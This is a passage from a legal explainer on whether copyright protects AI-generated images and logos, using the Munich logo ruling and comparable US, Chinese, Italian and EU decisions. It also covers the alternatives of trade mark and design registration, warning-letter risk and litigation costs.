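A person can also feed their own work into the AI. Kashtanova drew by hand a mask-like face with roses growing out of it, then had an AI turn the drawing into a realistic picture of a cyborg woman. The Office registered the picture, *Rose Enigma*, because the outline of the mask, the position of the features and the arrangement of the stems were still clearly visible. The registration does not cover the realistic lips and rosebuds or the lighting, which came from the AI. This decision is the best official support for the view that starting from one's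 own drawing is the safest method.

The same method failed for *Suryast*, which Ankit Sahni made by having an AI tool render a photograph he had taken of a sunset over a building in the style of Vincent van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Office's Review Board rejected his application in December 2023 because he had too little control over the result and, unlike in *Rose Enigma*, the output did not clearly show the copyrightable work he had supplied. On 8 May 2026 he took the dispute to a federal court in California.

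IP & Media Law Updates argues that Sahni may have a stronger case than Allen, because he started from his own photograph and both the photograph and the chosen style are visible in the result. The photograph does strengthen his case. If a viewer can still recognise his framing and composition, he should have copyright in those. The choice of Van Gogh's style adds little, because anyone may use a style. A German court following the Düsseldorf decision would probably reach the same result.

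Changes a person makes to the AI's output can count too. The Office gave the example of using inpainting in Midjourney to turn a meadow trail into a stream. Whether such changes are creative enough depends on the case. South Korea's guidance is similar. It limits protection to the part that a person changed or added, unless they selected and rearranged the AI output creatively.

### Italy and the EU institutions

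In January 2023, Italy's Court of Cassation, the country's highest civil court, ruled against the broadcaster RAI for using an artist's picture of a flower, *The Scent of the Night*, in the stage set of the Sanremo song festival without her permission. The artist had made the picture with an older kind of software, a program that draws fractals, which are patterns generated from mathematical formulas.

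In the RAI case, the court did not have to decide how much the software had contributed, because RAI raised that argument only in the final appeal, which was too late. The court did remark that an artist can use software and still create a work, although judges should then examine the creativity more strictly. Taylor Wessing makes the ruling sound broader than it was by presenting it as one of the few in the EU to protect a software-generated work because the essential design elements came from the artist.

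Unlike a generative AI, a fractal program has not learned from other people's pictures what a flower usually looks like, so a user who wants a flower has to find formulas and settings that produce one. This difference also favours the artist.

Law No. 132 of September 2025 amended Italian copyright law to state explicitly that it protects works of the *human* intellect even if their author made them with AI, provided that they result from the author's own intellectual work. The law does not specify how much a person must contribute, and an Italian court would still have to apply the CJEU's test of originality, as a German court does.

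The EU has no special rule for AI output. In the Council's summary of the 2024 questionnaire, most governments considered existing copyright principles adequate and saw no need for a new right. They thought AI output could qualify for copyright only if the human input was "significant". In March 2026, the European Parliament stated in a non-binding resolution that content generated entirely by AI should remain outside copyright.

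Neither document binds the CJEU. A contribution can be significant without dominating the picture, so the word "significant" does not necessarily support the Munich threshold. The word also comes from a political summary that was not written as a legal test.

### Where Munich stands

Taylor Wessing places the Munich ruling with the majority of case law, and is right to do so on the need for a human author. The comparison is less informative about prompts than it seems, because Thaler did not claim to have made any contribution and the claimant in Prague could not prove that he had made one.

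The Munich court is more open than the U.S. Copyright Office to claims based on prompts. Someone who relies on an extremely detailed prompt, or on a series of creative ones, can at least argue for copyright protection in a German court, whereas the Office would refuse registration without weighing how creative the prompts were. The Office is more generous about small human additions to a picture. It protects a creative element that a person drew even if the AI made most of the visible image, while the Munich court requires human choices to dominate the whole.

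The handshake logo would probably not have been protected by copyright in the United States, because its owner contributed only prompts. He would have had a better chance before the Beijing court, which in 2023 gave weight to Li's repeated adjustments, though Li made his more methodically. In the table, "work" means that copyright protects the picture.

| Jurisdiction | Authority | Date | Facts | Result |
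|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Copyright Office, *Zarya of the Dawn* | February 2023 | Comic with Midjourney images | Text and arrangement protected, individual images not |
| United States | Copyright Office, report | January 2025 | General guidance on AI output | Prompts alone not enough; visible human contributions protected |
| United States | Federal appeal court, *Thaler* | March 2025 | Machine named as sole author | No registration |
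| United States | Federal court in Colorado, *Allen* | No ruling found | Over 600 prompts, then edits | Open |
| China | Beijing Internet Court | November 2023 | Over 150 prompts, settings and adjustments | Work; the user is the author |
| China | Changshu People's Court | Public in 2025 | Revised prompts and Photoshop edits, with records | Work |
| China | Zhangjiagang People's Court | Public in 2025 | Prompted pictures of chairs, no original records | Not a work |
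| Czechia | Prague Municipal Court | October 2023 | One general prompt, authorship of it unproven | Not a work |
| Italy | Court of Cassation | January 2023 | Flower made with fractal software | Artist won; argument about software came too late |
| Italy | Parliament, Law No. 132 | September 2025 | General rule on works made with AI | Protected if they result from the author's intellectual work |
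| United Kingdom | Parliament, 1988 Act | In force since 1989 | Computer-generated works without a human author | Protected for 50 years; effect on generative AI unclear |
| EU | Council, summary of governments' views | December 2024 | Questionnaire on AI and copyright | Human input must be significant; not binding |
| Germany | Munich Local Court | February 2026 | Three logos made through prompts | Not works; protection possible if human creative elements dominate |

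## What can someone do with a logo that copyright does not protect?

The owner can keep using the logo, but cannot use copyright to stop anyone else from using it. Taylor Wessing describes the three Munich logos as public domain for copyright purposes. The defendant may therefore leave them on his website, and others may copy them from there.

Other rights can still stop someone from copying the logo. Trade mark and design protection do not depend on a person having made creative choices, so an AI-generated logo can qualify for either. The claimant sued only under the Copyright Act, and the Munich judgment does not record whether he had any other right.

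| Right | Condition | How to get it | Duration | Official fee | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German trade mark | Distinguishes one business's goods or services from those of others | Registration, or recognition through intensive use | Ten years, renewable without limit | 290 euros online, for up to three classes | Unrelated goods and services |
| Registered EU design | New, with individual character | Registration | Five years, renewable up to 25 | 350 euros | Nobody checks novelty beforehand |
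| German registered design | As above | Registration | As above | 60 euros online | Germany only |
| Unregistered EU design | As above | Publication in the EU | Three years | None | Stops only copying |
| Unfair-competition law | A competitor imitates a distinctive product by unfair means | Automatic | While the conditions last | None | Copying alone is lawful |
| Related right in photographs | A photograph, or a picture made in a similar way | Automatic | 50 years, normally from publication | None | Does not cover pictures that software generates |

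The German trade mark fee comes from FIM-Portal's *Marke anmelden*, an official description of the procedure as of July 2025. The German design fee comes from a fee sheet from the German Patent and Trade Mark Office (DPMA) that was current in spring 2025. The DPMA issued a new fee sheet on 1 July 2026, so applicants should check both figures.

### Trade marks

Someone can apply to register the logo as a trade mark, which lets customers recognise which business a product comes from. According to the DPMA, a sign qualifies if it can distinguish one business's goods or services from another's. The applicant does not have to name an author or explain how the logo was made. MTR Legal's *Understanding Copyright Aspects of AI-Generated Logos* therefore describes trade mark law as often the more effective tool for logos, which seems right for any business that sells something under its logo.

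Trademark applicants choose from 45 classes of goods and services. Each class beyond the third costs another 100 euros, and renewal after ten years costs at least 750 euros. According to a leaflet from a German chamber of commerce (IHK), applicants can't add goods or services after filing, so a business should think about its future products before it applies.

The main obstacle to trademark registration is distinctiveness. In *Sprung in die Freiheit (Bildmarke)* (2024), the Federal Patent Court (Bundespatentgericht) refused to register a black-and-white photograph for goods that included photographs and printed matter, because it lacked distinctive character. A logo with a book and a section sign might also lack distinctiveness for a website with legal texts, since it does little more than depict what the site offers. The handshake logo has a better chance for a job app if the hands and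 the bell form an unusual shape. AI-generated logos are probably more prone to this problem than most, because a general prompt tends to produce symbols that are already common in the industry.

When a picture may not be distinctive enough to register as a trade mark on its own, many businesses register it together with a distinctive name. This makes registration easier, but the protection then rests mostly on the name, and a competitor who copies only the picture may not infringe the trade mark.

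A trade mark also protects a logo only against use in the course of trade, and normally only for identical or similar goods and services. The owner of a job app with a handshake logo could stop a rival recruitment service from using a confusingly similar one, but usually could not stop a bakery. If the owner does not use the mark for five years, others can have it removed from the register. A trade mark would have suited the Munich claimant badly, because he had put his logos on a personal website and, as far as the judgment shows, sold nothing under them.

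### Designs

A design right protects the appearance of a product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/715* (2026), which replaced the old EU design regulation on 1 July 2026, expressly counts logos as products (Article 4). A design must be new, meaning that no identical design was public before (Article 6). It must also have individual character, meaning that its overall impression on an informed user differs from that of earlier designs (Article 7). Taylor Wessing's remark that distinctive character is enough for both trade marks and designs is therefore imprecise.

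Neither condition requires creative effort from the designer. Breuking says the CJEU confirmed this in *Deity Shoes* (C-323/24), a case about shoes based on components from a supplier's catalogue. So a logo that is too ordinary for copyright can still be protected as a design, although a plain envelope in front of a plain building might resemble too many earlier logos to qualify.

Each further design in the same EU application costs 125 euros, so registering the three Munich logos together would have cost 600 euros for the first five years. Keeping a single design for the full 25 years costs 1,850 euros at current rates, including renewal fees that rise from 150 to 700 euros.

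A registered design can be enforced even against someone who created the same logo independently. This matters for AI output because another user with a similar prompt may get a similar picture. An unregistered design is free but protects only against copying (Article 20(4)).

The Munich defendant had copied the logos, so an unregistered EU design right might have suited the claimant better than copyright. The claimant had published the logos by 3 July 2025, the date of his letter, so any such right will expire by July 2028. He would have had to sue in a regional court, because German local courts do not hear claims based on EU designs.

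The plaintiff might also have failed in claiming an unregistered EU design. The three years of protection start only if specialists in the sector could reasonably have come across the published design in the normal course of business (Article 12), which is doubtful for a logo on a personal website.

The same standard determines whether publication counts against a later application to register the design. Designers have 12 months after publishing a design to apply (Article 8), and the claimant's period ended by July 2026. But if his website was too obscure to start the unregistered right, it was also too obscure to destroy the logos' novelty, so he might still be able to register them.

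### Does a design need a human designer?

Breuking and a colleague tested this with the plate he made in Midjourney. They stated in the application that the plate "was created entirely through Artificial Intelligence" and that nobody had edited it. The EU Intellectual Property Office accepted it as EU design 015064798-0001, and it was still on the register in January 2026.

Under recital 18 of the European Union regulation, the office in principle registers designs without examining whether they meet the conditions for protection, so the registration does not prove that the plate meets them. Nobody has decided whether the plate was new or whether it needed a human designer.

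Breuking has better arguments in the text of the law. The regulation never defines "designer". Article 14 gives the right to "the designer or the designer's successor in title", but he reads this as a rule about ownership that doesn't restrict how the design is made. He takes "persons" in the regulation to mean anyone who can hold rights, including companies. An applicant may also leave the designer's name out of the application (Article 42(3)).

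Other provisions suggest that the designer must be a human being. The designer has a right to be named in the register (Article 18), which they can waive, and an employee's designs belong to the employer. *Deity Shoes* does not settle the question either, because a designer who need not be creative may still have to be a person.

Taylor Wessing notes that the German Federal Court of Justice ruled on a similar question in patent law in 2024. The court held that only a natural person can be an inventor, but it let Stephen Thaler name himself as the inventor of something his AI system had found. The ruling supports Breuking's fallback argument that the person who writes the prompt is the designer. This argument is plausible because protection under design law does not depend on how much that person contributed creatively.

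For registered designs, the lack of a human designer may rarely matter in practice. Article 27 contains a closed list of reasons for declaring a design invalid, and this is not one of them. A design can be declared invalid because its holder is not entitled to it, but only the person who is entitled may raise this, and if a design has no designer, there may be no such person. Article 17 also presumes that the registered holder is entitled to the design.

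The owner of an unregistered design has no such presumption and must show why the right belongs to them. The 12-month period is also less certain, because it covers only publications that originate with the designer or the designer's successor. If a court held that the AI user was neither, publishing the logo on the user's own website could destroy its novelty. It is therefore safer to apply for registration before publishing an AI-generated logo.

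### Unfair imitation

German law generally lets people imitate anything that no exclusive right covers. Section 4 no. 3 of the Act against Unfair Competition (UWG) makes an exception for a business that unfairly offers imitations of a competitor's goods or services. The business acts unfairly if it causes avoidable confusion about where the goods or services come from, exploits or damages the competitor's reputation, or dishonestly obtained the information it needed to make the imitation. The original must also have features by which customers recognise its origin.

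Suppose a rival job app adopts the handshake logo, and people looking for the original app download the rival by mistake. If the logo is already well known among job seekers, the original app's company has a reasonable claim, even though an AI drew the handshake. The company should act quickly, because such claims normally expire after six months.

Nothing in the Munich case suggests that the two men were competitors, so ignoring the claimant's warning would hardly count as unfair competition.

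### The related right in photographs

Section 72 of the German Copyright Act protects simple photographs and "products manufactured in a similar manner" for 50 years. This right requires no creativity, so an AI user might hope that a generated picture counts as such a product.

The Munich judge remarked in passing that wholly software-generated output gets no related right (AG München, paragraph 19). The remark does not mention section 72, but it fits the wording of that section. Even a photorealistic generated image is not made in a similar manner to a photograph, because a camera records light from something in front of it, while an image generator calculates a picture from noise and a prompt.

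Someone who prints the logo and photographs the printout would, at most, get a right in that photograph, and anyone could still copy the logo from the original file.

### What an AI provider's terms can and cannot do

Providers of AI tools often agree in their terms of use that the output belongs to the user. This protects the user against the provider, who cannot later demand the logo back or charge for it. MTR Legal advises users to check the terms for limits on use and for any promise of exclusivity.

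A contract binds only the people who agree to it. The Munich defendant had no contract with the provider about the claimant's logos, so the provider's terms could not have stopped him from copying them. The provider also cannot transfer a copyright that never existed. The claimant's premium subscription may have come with better terms than a free account, but those terms could not have given him a right against the defendant.

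The terms may also forbid commercial use on some plans, or allow the provider to deliver similar pictures to other customers. A user who breaks the terms is in breach of contract even if copyright does not protect the picture.

### What a client should ask a designer

A designer can normally grant a client an exclusive right to use a logo, and even the designer must then respect that right. If the logo has no copyright, the designer cannot grant this right, even if the contract says otherwise.

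A client can still claim damages if the designer breaks a promise not to sell the same logo to anyone else. But that promise doesn't bind a stranger who finds the logo online.

A client who cares about copyright should therefore ask before signing whether the designer will use AI and for which parts of the logo. The client may also want a warranty that the logo is a work protected by copyright, but a careful designer might refuse, because nobody can be sure how a court would judge a logo made partly with AI. A more realistic agreement would have the designer draw certain elements by hand, which can bring them within copyright, and hand over the drafts with the finished file. Another client may be happy with a cheaper AI-generated logo and spend the difference on a trade mark.

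The contract should also cover design rights. Under Article 14 of the EU regulation, these rights belong to the designer and pass automatically only to an employer. A freelancer keeps them unless the contract transfers them, and the transfer of a registered design is void unless it is in writing and both sides sign it (Article 31).

Finally, the client should have somebody search for similar logos, because using an AI-generated logo that is too close to another company's trade mark can infringe that trade mark, even if the logo has no copyright protection.

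### If a stranger registers the logo first

A copier can also apply to register the logo as a trade mark, because trade mark offices do not ask who created it. The copier might then demand that the original user stop using the logo or pay for a licence.

The owner of copyright in a logo can normally have a later trade mark cancelled without proving that the applicant meant any harm. The user of an unprotected logo has to rely on the rule against bad faith instead. Under sections 8 and 50 of the German Trade Mark Act, anyone can ask the DPMA to declare a mark invalid if the applicant acted in bad faith when filing.

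Bad faith is not easy to prove. In a 2009 case about chocolate Easter bunnies (C-529/07), the CJEU held that an applicant does not act in bad faith merely by knowing that somebody else already uses the sign. The applicant's intentions also matter, for example whether they had no plan to use the mark and only wanted to keep the other person out of the market. The earlier user can support the accusation with dated copies of their website and any letter in which the copier asked for money. Anyone whose business depends on a logo would do better to register it first, which costs 290 euros.

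A stranger's design registration is easier to challenge. If the logo was already public when the stranger applied, it was not new, and anyone may pay 320 euros to ask the EU office to declare the design invalid. The 12-month period does not help the stranger, because they did not design the logo. The original user may meanwhile keep using the logo, because Article 24 allows people to continue a use they began in good faith before the application.

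Article 27 lets a copyright owner challenge a design that uses their work without permission. The user of a logo that copyright does not protect cannot make this argument either.

### A warning letter can backfire

German copyright owners normally send a warning letter before they sue, as the Munich claimant did in July 2025. If copyright protects the logo, the infringer generally has to pay the cost of the letter. If it does not, section 97a(4) of the Copyright Act lets the recipient claim the necessary costs of their defence from the sender, unless the sender could not have recognised at the time that the letter was unjustified.

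That excuse was fairly good in July 2025, when no German court had published a ruling on logos made by prompting an AI. It is weaker now for someone who typed two general lines and accepted the result. Someone who wrote a long series of specific prompts can still point out that lawyers disagree and that a local court's ruling binds nobody else.

The fees are modest, but the two sides cannot always recover the same amount. LexMea's *Rechtsanwaltsvergütungsgesetz*, a copy of the German law on lawyers' fees, lists one full fee as 652 euros for a dispute worth 10,000 euros. A lawyer who answers a warning letter usually charges 1.3 times that fee, or about 1,032 euros with expenses and VAT. If the letter is justified and goes to a private individual, the sender can usually recover only the fees for a dispute worth 1,000 euros, or about 168 euros. The rule on unjustified letters has no such cap.

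Warning letters based on trade marks and designs carry a similar risk. German courts can award damages to a business that loses money because of an unjustified warning, for instance by taking a product off the market. This matters for the holder of an EU design because the office will not have checked whether the design was new.

### What it costs to lose in court

The court ordered the claimant to pay the costs but did not state the amount, which can be estimated from official tables. The current rates have applied since 1 June 2025, according to Brandenburg's *Kostenvoranschlag zur Bewilligung von Prozesskostenhilfe* (2025), so they cover a lawsuit filed after the letter of July 2025.

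The court charges three fees for an ordinary first-instance judgment. For a claim valued at 10,000 euros, one fee is 283 euros (LexMea's *Gerichtskostengesetz*), so the total is 849 euros. Each lawyer normally earns 2.5 fees of 652 euros for the written and oral parts of the case, plus 20 euros for expenses and 19 per cent VAT, or 1,963.50 euros in all. Bayern's *Kostenvoranschlag zur Bewilligung von Prozesskostenhilfe*, the Bavarian edition of the same table, gives the same result, with a total of 2,813 euros for the court and one lawyer.

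| Who had a lawyer? | Cost to the loser |
|---|---|
| Neither side | 849 euros |
| One side | about 2,813 euros |
| Both sides | 4,776 euros |

The published judgment does not show which line applied in Munich. Travel costs or an expert's fee would add to the total, and the loser would pay slightly less if the winner can reclaim VAT.

An unsuccessful appeal would have added about 5,525 euros, more than doubling the claimant's bill. Court fees and lawyers' fees are both higher on appeal, and both sides would have needed a lawyer in the regional court. If both men had also had lawyers in the local court, losing twice would have cost the claimant around 10,300 euros, slightly more than the value the court had placed on the dispute.

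A claimant who realises at the hearing that the case is hopeless can save money by withdrawing the claim before the hearing ends. The court then normally charges one fee instead of three, which would have saved 566 euros in this case. The claimant would still have to pay the other side's lawyer.
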